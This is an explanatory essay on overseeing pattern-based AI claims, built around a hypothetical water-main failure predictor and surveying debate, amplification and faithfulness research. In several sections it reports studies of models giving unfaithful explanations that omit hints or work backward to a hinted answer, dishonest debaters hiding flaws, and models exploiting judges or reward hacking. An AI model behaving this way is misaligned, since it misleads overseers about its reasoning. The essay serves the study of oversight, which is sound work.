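# How non-experts can oversee AI claims that rest on observed patterns rather than arguments

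## Claims backed by arguments and claims backed by patterns

Many claims AI systems make rest on patterns the systems learned from large numbers of past cases. A system may correctly predict that a loan will default or a pipe will fail, yet have no chain of reasoning that a person could check. Research on AI oversight asks how people can supervise systems that outperform them in some field, and most of its methods work on arguments. This leaves a problem for anyone who must act on a claim that has no supporting argument and who lacks the expertise to judge it on sight.

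In a hypothetical case, a city buys an AI system that has learned from decades of records on its water mains, including their pipes, soils, pressures and repairs. Each January the system lists the blocks where a main is likely to burst within the year. This January the list includes a block of Mill Street, without reasons. An official in the public works office who has no training in engineering must decide whether to replace the main. If she orders the work, the city pays for a new main and closes a shopping street for weeks, possibly to replace a sound pipe. If she leaves the main in place and it bursts, the water will wash out the road and flood several cellars.

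The official is the overseer here, meaning the person or body that must decide whether to accept or act on an AI system's claim. The claim she must judge seems to be pattern-based, which means that it rests on a regularity learned from many cases and has no stepwise argument behind it. A stepwise argument is a chain of reasons in which someone can check each step separately.

The example resembles real cases. Water Online's *Fukuyama City*, a vendor's case study, describes a Japanese city that ranked 135,176 pipe segments by risk and then compared the ranking with the next year's leaks. A better-documented case comes from Syracuse, New York, where Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018) worked with the city to build the model described in *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks*. Syracuse has 5,263 blocks and can afford to replace the mains on about 52 of them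 every three years. In a test on years not used in training, 32 of the 52 blocks the model ranked riskiest had a break within three years, compared with about four expected from picking 52 blocks at random. One important difference from the invented model is that the Syracuse team published their model's inputs and how much each one mattered, so an official there can examine more than the list.

### Two ways of knowing

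The distinction between the two kinds of support comes from work on debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the method with people as the debaters. They wanted a procedure that would let people use a manageable number of human judgements to extract any knowledge a model contains. Their working hypothesis, which they don't argue for at length, was that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning, including logic and computation. The other is learning and generalising from data, including pattern matching and Bayesian updating (revising a probability as evidence comes in). They describe debate as a way to verify things by step-by-step reasoning.

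In the Mill Street case, one debater claims that the main will burst because mains on blocks like this one usually do. The other denies it, and the official has to find out who is right. Barnes said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that debate works badly, or at least very inefficiently, when a model's claim rests on a heuristic that held up across all its training data. To check the claim, the judge would have to go back through the data, and nobody can do that every time such a claim comes up. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions would turn out to lack arguments that people could verify through debate as it stood. Unless someone finds a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably catch the flaws, people will need some ground for trusting what models have learned from data.

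The division between arguments and patterns is rough, because most practical arguments ultimately rest on observed patterns. Suppose an engineer tells the official that the main should be replaced because it is cast iron, the soil is corrosive, and cast iron fails early in corrosive soil. The official can check each step, but the third is itself a pattern that somebody found by looking at a lot of broken pipe.

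An argument can also support a claim that rests on a pattern. The official might reason that the system's past lists were mostly right, that this year's pipes resemble last year's, and that this year's list is therefore probably mostly right too. A non-expert can check much of this stepwise argument, but it is only a reason to trust the system. It doesn't explain why the main under Mill Street would burst.

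### Three claims that look the same from outside

All the official sees is a block number. Quite different things could lie behind it, and they call for different responses from her.

The system may have found a pattern that no one can explain. Something close to this happened in Syracuse. Kumar and colleagues found that adding the year of installation improved their model, even though it already included the pipe's age and material. They suggest that the city bought pipe from different vendors in different years, and that some vendors' pipe was worse. This explanation is plausible, but they report no test of it, and the model would have predicted just as well if they had never thought of it. If a pattern involved hundreds of inputs, in combinations that engineers have no name for, nobody could explain it, including the people who built the system.

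Or the system may have something more like a tacit skill, the ability to judge or perform well without being able to state how. The standard source is *The Tacit Dimension*, in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the examples of riding a bicycle, swimming, recognising a face and diagnosing a disease at the bedside. A cyclist may be entirely wrong about how she keeps her balance and still cycle perfectly well. Polanyi also cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables brought them on, they named the wrong ones.

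Tacit skill differs from an unexplained pattern in that other people can often recover the cues behind it. Polanyi notes that subjects could easily observe the shock syllables once an experimenter had pointed them out. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. Researchers then held structured interviews with them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers later turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. Polanyi would caution that such analysis is always incomplete, because nobody picks up a skill just by learning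 its parts; there is also a knack to combining them.

An AI system could be in the nurses' position. An engineer who saw forty flagged blocks side by side might notice that they're all downhill of the old reservoir, and the claim would then have a reason attached. But she might also see nothing, and the official can't tell in advance which will happen.

The third possibility is that a good argument exists but is too long for anyone to follow. The system might have simulated corrosion, frost and pressure for every length of pipe in the city, in a calculation with a hundred thousand steps, any one of which an engineer could check quickly. Even small questions can need long arguments. When Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics puzzles, two of the honest arguments had reached around thirty claims with less than half of each laid out. A dishonest debater can also use this length to hide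 a flaw from the opponent. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer far more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify. This is partly because the arguments are long and partly because experts rely on tacit skill, since an expert may trust her own concepts from experience without deriving them from anything simpler.

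If the official mistakes a long argument for a mere pattern, she loses the chance to spot-check it. She could hire an engineer to go through fifty steps chosen at random, and a bad step would count against the conclusion. If she instead insists on reasons when the system has only a pattern, she may well get them, but they may be worth about as much as the ones the shock subjects gave. When a claim rests only on a pattern, she has to look at how often the system has been right and how it learned what it did.

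### When a learned pattern deserves trust

The best guidance on how the learning happened comes from research on people. Gary Klein had spent his career studying skilled intuition, for instance in fire commanders who pick a good course of action without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had spent his on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

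They give two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning that things a person could observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a real chance to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders and nurses meet both conditions fairly well. Someone who picks individual stocks fails the first, since the price would already reflect any valid public cue. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is sound, because it tends to depend on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality. So the official would do better to ask what the system learned from than how certain it is about Mill Street.

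Are water mains a regular environment? Broadly, yes. Barfuss (2023), in *Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada*, surveyed 802 utilities with almost 400,000 miles of pipe between them. Break rates at a single utility vary by year and season, but the rates for each pipe material hold fairly steady over time, and they differ enormously: 28.6 breaks per 100 miles a year for cast iron against 2.9 for PVC. Ductile iron breaks over six times as often in highly corrosive soil as in soil of low corrosivity. ("Steady" is slightly generous. The cast-iron rate had fallen 18 per cent since the 2018 survey, apparently because utilities are replacing the old pipe.)

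These regularities describe thousands of miles of pipe, but the official has to decide about one block. Syracuse has about 500 miles of main under its 5,263 blocks, so a block holds just under a tenth of a mile. At the cast-iron rate, a block of that size breaks about once in 37 years, which is too rarely to justify digging up a shopping street. A useful list has to combine many weak cues. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can beat people where cues are weak, because algorithms detect faint regularities and apply them consistently, though their accuracy stays limited. The regularity condition is therefore looser for the AI system than for a human expert, and the system can learn something in an environment where a person would learn very little.

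Feedback is the harder condition to meet. Its speed hardly matters, since a system that trains on an archive gets ten years of outcomes at once. But it must be as clear as it would need to be for people, and the Syracuse records were not clear. They put every failure under the same label, from a winter crack to the collapse of a whole street. The city's digital map gave age, diameter and material for only 2 per cent of the mains, so Kumar and colleagues filled in much of the rest from handwritten field notebooks, old property tax records and rules of thumb. They had no usable data on nearby construction, one of the causes that local people suspected. The model still did well. But a system trained on such labels predicts a "main break or leak" of any severity, while the official is deciding whether to prevent a flood.

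Once the city acts on the list, the model's predictions become harder to check. If the official replaces the main under Mill Street, nobody will learn whether the old one would have burst. Syracuse also used its model to decide where to put leak sensors, and the sensors found leaks. Some of those were probably real successes. But a city that puts more sensors where the model predicts leaks will detect more leaks there, and if it records them as confirmed predictions, the model's record improves partly because of where the sensors are. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where feedback misleads in this sort of way. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he was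 predicting. A city could protect itself by putting some sensors on randomly chosen blocks and by leaving a few flagged mains in the ground, if it is willing to risk their bursting.

The official's system meets the condition of regularity but only partly meets the condition of feedback, which was decent for the years before anyone used the list and worse for every year after. The system could therefore have learned something real about pipes. She can find out whether it did by checking its error rate on cases with known answers.

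Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but a rater who can't tell whether an answer is right will reward the one that sounds right. Barnes and Christiano expected almost any incentive scheme to have this effect where nobody has the true answers to score against. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a sharper version of the point about AI systems that do safety research. It argues that where human judgement is systematically flawed, approval does not show correctness, and training on approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument and not a measurement, but Syracuse illustrates what it could mean in practice. Most people would find a list of the city's oldest pipes a plausible prediction of breaks, but when Kumar and colleagues ranked blocks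 by pipe age alone, about five of the top 52 broke within three years, hardly better than chance. A system trained on officials' approval could easily have produced that list. The city can avoid this by training on actual breaks, which don't depend on what anyone thought of the prediction. Where outcomes arrive too late, or never, ratings may be the only training signal available.

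## Why debate and task decomposition struggle with pattern-based claims

People who rate an AI system's answers may not know enough to judge them. The two best-known proposals for helping them are debate (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) and amplification (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). In amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining AI answers to its parts. Both methods depend on decomposition, which means splitting a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer.

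### From the question to the verdict

Most theoretical work on debate uses a version in which one debater supports its answer with a few smaller claims that together imply it, and the other picks the claim it thinks is false. The first debater then supports that claim with even smaller claims. They repeat this until they reach a disagreement the judge can settle by herself, and whoever wins that point wins the debate.

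*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. The judge can then look up which version is in use without having read most of the code.

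In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explained why that lookup can decide a debate about the whole program. The explanation is part of a sketch of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It starts with a tree of every possible argument and counterargument, with a human judge at the end of every branch. The tree is too large to run in full, so a real debate follows only one path through it. But good debaters foresee where each path leads and choose accordingly, so the result is evidence of who would have won if the judges had considered everything. Similarly, a single game of Go is evidence of who the better player is.

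Debate therefore assumes that every true answer has a supporting argument, possibly much too long to read, in which a person could judge each step. The theoretical results make the same assumption. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge limited to quick computations could, with the help of two debaters with unlimited computing power, decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript. But these results concern questions whose answers follow from the information given. However long the official studied the city's file on Mill Street, it would not be enough to deduce that the main will burst this year, because the system's prediction is based on what it learned from other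 pipes.

Under amplification, the official would split "Will this main burst within the year?" into parts, such as what the pipe is made of, how corrosive the soil is, how often the main has leaked and how other mains like it have fared. AI assistants would answer the parts, with no opponent to challenge them, and she would combine their answers into a verdict. Developers could then train a system to give her combined answer directly and let her use that system as an assistant on harder questions. The method works if the assistants can answer the parts and she knows how to combine the answers.

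She can look up the first three parts of her question. The difficulty is in the fourth, which depends on which mains count as similar, and the system learned that from the archive. If she splits that part again, she might ask whether an old joint matters more in clay than in sand, and the answer will be that it did in past cases. She also has to decide how much a leak nine years ago should matter compared with clay soil, which she doesn't know and an engineer might not know either.

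Debate has the same problem. If the main really is about to burst, the honest debater can list its features, but they don't imply that it will burst, and there is no smaller claim to debate next. Meanwhile, the opponent can argue that the main hasn't leaked for nine years and that a typical cast-iron block breaks only about once in 37 years. A judge who follows the rules will tend to side with the opponent, so debate could lead her to reject a correct pattern-based claim, which is worse than failing to confirm it. UK AISI concede that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples, and that this would narrow the range of questions debate can answer. They also expect that systems may have difficulty translating such knowledge into deductive arguments during training.

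### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found a related problem with claims that do have an argument behind them. In their experiments, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest illustration asks whether RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long, has a prime factor other than itself. The honest debater says yes. It runs a standard test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors, and it gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says no, arguing that there is no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X. Both debaters know that one of these two claims must be false. But to say reliably which one, the honest debater would have to be able to factor RSA-2048, and nobody knows a fast way to factor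 numbers of that kind. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

It doesn't help if the debaters go into more detail by dividing the range of possible factors into ever smaller intervals. Almost every interval is free of factors, so a judge who checks one will almost certainly find nothing wrong. She can't tell an honest argument, whose steps are all correct, from a dishonest one with only a few false steps unless she checks a large share of them.

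Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are easy to find and factors of a huge number are not, so the failure to find a flaw is much stronger evidence that none exists in the first case. In their physics puzzles, though, they found no such distinguishing feature. An honest debater there may be right that its argument has no flaw, because it would have noticed one. To win, it has to convince the judge of this, and its reason may be something it can't convey, such as "an intuition based on seeing many examples".

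The discussion beneath their post gives a good example of such an intuition. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and that another is cleaner. This feeling may be excellent evidence that the messy approach hides a mistake, but a judge without that experience hears only that one debater distrusts the other. So even when a question has a good stepwise argument, the debaters may need pattern knowledge to recognise which arguments are sound.

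In the original theory, debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Real debaters have limits, and Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can then trust essentially only what the debaters' own computation could verify. They had hoped debate would cover the complexity class PSPACE, and even more with a rule that lets debaters question copies of their opponents. With debaters limited to feasible computations, they are left with the class MA, which is roughly the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly with the help of some random choices. Debaters could simply write out such a proof and have it checked instead of debating. A judge can still trust a long argument if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

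This limit is a particular problem for learned patterns. Training may use vastly more computation than any one debate, and a system can't reproduce for the judge what it learned from decades of records. Amplification has a similar weakness. A question may split into parts that the AI assistants can't answer, and no one can always tell a good split from a bad one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

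Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think AI systems are more likely to surpass people in learned knowledge of the world than in computing power, the advantage that the theory of debate mostly assumes. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This problem appears to be intractable in general, so if AlphaFold seems to solve it, that is probably because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. They model debate as a learning problem in which the debaters must discover the right answers from the judge's verdicts. But the model still requires every correct answer to have arguments that can win a debate, so it doesn't cover claims supported only by a good track record.

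### What the experiments with judges tested

Most experiments on debate have tested something easier than bringing out learned patterns. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see. The judges answered questions about it using the debaters' arguments and quotations. For comparison, other judges took part in a consultancy, where they questioned a single expert who argued for one answer, which could be wrong. With human experts, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. Dishonest human consultants deceived them 40 per cent of the time.

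Debate had no such advantage when the experts were AI systems. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy, partly because the AI systems of 2023 argued badly for wrong answers, which made dishonest consultants easy to spot. The judges were also somewhat overconfident. In debates between humans, when judges were at least 95 per cent confident, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

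*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that took up the same question with language models as judges. Khan and colleagues kept the hidden text and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also tried questions without a hidden text, and on those, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

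When a debate is about a hidden text, the debaters have read something the judge hasn't, and they can show her the relevant passage. She may misread it or lack the context, but a quotation can still settle the dispute. A system that has learned from a hundred thousand pipe records has no passage to quote that says the Mill Street main will burst. The hidden-text results therefore show that debate can move checkable evidence from an expert to a layperson, but they are little evidence of how well it works for expertise that consists of having seen many cases. Tests without a hidden text are closer to the situation with pattern-based claims, and their results are weaker.

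Newer experiments have dropped the hidden text more often. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Both groups judged more accurately after debate. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0 per cent, about twice as much as debate did.

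Carro and colleagues tested debate on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. By design, about half of the judges began with a false general belief on the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised the share of correct human judgements from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a real improvement, although random guessing would give 50 per cent. Consultancy left the share about the same. When groups of people combined their answers by weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent.

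Other recent work uses debate to produce training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the labels a weak judge gives after a debate with those it gives after a consultancy or after seeing only the answer. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best at a given gap in skill, though every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues report that debate training makes models less prone to exploit flaws in the judge's scoring than ordinary training on AI feedback does. This is relevant to the worry that training on ratings rewards whatever sounds right. But Carro and colleagues, citing another study, note that debaters can also learn to exploit the judge.

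None of the experiments with human judges described here isolates claims supported only by a learned pattern. Researchers could do this fairly easily by training a model on past cases with known outcomes and having two debaters argue over its predictions for new cases. They could then compare the judge's accuracy with the model's, which might well be higher.

### Protocols that tolerate uncertainty

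Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to address the obfuscated arguments problem. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. After the opening round, the prover gains only when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error.

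For example, suppose the prover has split a false claim into q subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover must then pick one. It will probably pick a true subclaim, on which the estimator was off by only 1/q, so it earns very little from hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

The guarantee rests on some demanding assumptions. An honest prover must be able to find a split in which it can answer every subclaim correctly. The person at the end must judge correctly. And the argument must be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. The guarantee also holds only on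 average over many questions. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each individual question, under the same stability condition. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it, and a debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly marked as supporting it. An opponent who picks a paper at random from those marked as supporting the claim therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a wrongly marked one, since a sixth is a quarter of two thirds. But if the debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single wrongly marked paper would overturn the majority, and the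 opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The opponent can object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the debater then loses.

The saving grows when the subclaims have subclaims of their own. With 99 at each level, a tree three levels deep ends in 970,299 small claims. If the argument is as robust as the two-thirds majority at every level, one run of the protocol still has at least a 1 in 64 chance (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4) of catching a false claim. A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold doesn't get this saving, because one bad step among n ruins it and a random check has only a 1 in n chance of finding that step. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on human judgements and uses no information about how people arrive at them.

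These protocols struggle with how pattern-based claims combine cues, although they should otherwise suit claims that usually rest on many weak cues, none of them decisive. Li and colleagues require everyone to agree before the debate on a simple rule for getting from the subclaims to the claim, such as taking the majority. For the Mill Street main, the rule that turns age, soil, pressure and past leaks into a prediction is what the system learned. If the official could verify that rule by looking at it, she wouldn't need a debate. Imitative generalisation is a proposal that tries to supply something like a rule people can judge, by searching for instructions that they find plausible and can use to predict the data themselves.

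*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a method in which a person questions a single AI model, with no second debater, and checks some of the details it gives. A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however the model answered. In the paper's main example, a model claims that a conference schedule it drew up contains no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. She then draws requirements at random and checks them against the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a violation. She may also ask the model to explain itself, which can show her where to look next but doesn't count as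 evidence.

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/p, where p is the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. If the non-expert tolerates a probability δ of accepting a false claim, she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ. To account for her own mistakes, she sets p = 1 − c(1 − q), where q is the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c is the lowest probability that she executes the check correctly.

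Random checks can take more work than going through the whole list. With 100 requirements, a tolerance of 5 per cent and no mistakes by the organiser, she would need 299 passed checks, about three times as many. Random checks are worthwhile when a false claim would often fail them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two matrices, where a simple random test catches a wrong product at least half of the time. Under their assumptions about how often people make mistakes, five such tests keep the risk of accepting a wrong product to about 3 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for working out the whole product by hand. They have not yet tested the protocol with people. In simulations with AI models in both roles, whether the accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the pair of models.

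The official could confirm that the Mill Street pipe is cast iron, that it dates from 1931 and that the soil is as corrosive as the system's records say. But a main that will last another thirty years could pass all of these checks. They would expose an error in the data, but nobody can say how likely they are to expose a false prediction, so under this rule passing them is not evidence for the prediction. The only check certain to expose a false prediction is to wait until next January. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to statements that some procedure can show to be true or false, and for this prediction the procedure takes a year.

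### Subtasks that need judgement

All of these methods eventually require a human judge to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues allow for her making mistakes, but they assume that she has a procedure that gives the right answer when she follows it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that she will have one for questions about the safety of advanced AI. For example, she might have to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. She can't look up the answer, and experts may disagree about it. If she gets it wrong, every conclusion that relies on the experiment may be invalid.

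They think decomposition still helps when each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is so in alignment research. They have a separate worry about combining uncertain parts whose errors are correlated. Pattern-based claims give a particular reason to doubt that the parts will be easier to judge. Answering "How much does this water main resemble the ones that burst?" takes nearly the same expertise as answering "Will it burst?", even though the first is a subquestion of the second.

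Some evidence suggests that splitting a task can make judgement less reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Whether a step is acceptable often depends on how the rest of the argument uses it.

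A judge's errors can also multiply when its verdicts are used for training. When a system learns from labelled examples, k wrong labels need cause only about k extra mistakes, plus smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues show that learning from debate can be much more fragile. For any number d greater than 1, they construct problems that the debaters could master with d mistakes if the judge never erred, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows like d times k. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how typical they are, but they are a reason to doubt that occasional bad verdicts will have little effect on training.

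### Debating the record

The official can get more from a debate by asking how the system's earlier lists turned out, rather than whether the Mill Street main will burst. The answer breaks down into small claims, one for each block on an old list. She can check each claim in the city's repair files and combine the results just by counting.

Suppose the debater defending the system claims that most of the 52 blocks on the list from three years ago have broken since, and names 32 of them. If the claim is false, at most 26 blocks broke, so at least six of the 32 entries must be wrong. By the reasoning of Li and colleagues, checking one entry at random would then have about a 19 per cent chance of finding an error, and checking ten different entries would have about a 92 per cent chance. The official could check ten entries in an afternoon. If the defender named only 27 blocks, one wrong entry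 would overturn the majority, and the opponent could object that the claim was too sensitive. The defender might then retreat to claiming that at least a third of the blocks broke, which would be false only if ten or more of the 27 entries were wrong.

The experiments with hidden texts are a better guide here than they were for the single prediction, because the record is a text that both debaters have read and can quote from, but the official hasn't read. An opponent has good reason to look for the entries that make the system look best. It might point out that the "break" on one street was a dripping joint, which the city filed under the same label as a collapsed road. The official has to judge whether a dripping joint should count, and she is well placed to do so because she knows she is trying to prevent floods.

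Before the debate, she has to make sure the old list comes complete from the city's own files, as the organiser's list of requirements did, or the defender could leave out the blocks that never broke. She should also choose which year's list to examine before either debater argues for one. If the city replaced some of the listed mains, those blocks have no outcome to look up, so the debaters must settle how to treat them before anyone starts counting.

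## Questioning the system about its reasons and its other answers

Most people who doubt a claim start by asking about it, which is simpler than holding a debate. Suppose the vendor of the pipe system adds a chat window, and the official asks why Mill Street is on the list. The reply is that the main is old cast iron in corrosive soil and that it leaked nine years ago.

The reply sounds sensible, but she could take it in two ways. She could read it as an account of how the system reached its prediction, which is called faithful if it describes the process the system used and unfaithful if it describes another. Or she could read it as an argument for replacing the main, which could be good or bad regardless of what the system did. She could also ask other questions, such as what the risk is over two years, and check whether the answers are consistent.

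### Right answer, wrong explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of an unfaithful explanation. The company's researchers traced what happened inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the routes gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which it hadn't used. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

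Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, we have little reason to expect a model's explanations to match its methods in other fields. Engineers have written a lot about why water mains burst, so a chatbot trained on their writing could give a fluent answer about Mill Street regardless of what the pipe system had learned.

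Some explanations do match the model's internal computation. When the researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, the model's written working agreed with what they saw inside it. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation they could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer. A reader who saw only the written working would have had trouble telling these cases apart. Looking inside the model isn't yet practical for overseers, since in 2025 it took a few hours of human effort to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

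People also give unfaithful explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen 40 per cent of the time, and the pair on the far left 12 per cent. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories about what would plausibly cause it, and that an outsider with the same theories would give the same explanation. So asking a human engineer instead wouldn't by itself solve the official's problem.

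### How often models leave out what drove the answer

Early work on language models found an effect much like the one with the stockings. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always the first one. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, and wrote reasoning that supported the choice without mentioning the pattern.

Later researchers measured such omissions by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints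 changed 10,276 answers, and individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of their changed answers. When the hint suggested what the user believed, the models acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time.

An overseer may see even less than these figures suggest, because many systems show her only the final answer and not the reasoning. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain and small differences between models mean little.

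Counting omissions also misses explanations that cite factors irrelevant to the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that catches both errors. Researchers insert a phrase into the question, then check whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the phrase. The explanation fails if it omits a phrase that changed the decision or mentions one that didn't.

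The official could use this idea by asking the vendor to delete the nine-year-old leak from a copy of the file and run the prediction again. If Mill Street drops off the list, the leak mattered. If its position doesn't change, the chatbot's explanation looks doubtful, although the leak might still matter in combination with something else.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Most of its tasks were close to the Mill Street case, because models made predictions from short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. A second model saw the first model's answer about one patient and predicted what the first model would say about another who differed in at most two features. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should have made the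 second model's predictions more accurate.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent gains 9 of a possible 30 points and scores 0.3. Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found scores from 0.11 to 0.37. The models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks, which Nisbett and Wilson doubted was true of the shoppers. That access wouldn't help the official if the vendor had attached a chatbot to a separate prediction system, because the chatbot would be an outsider too.

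Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on which model wrote them, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

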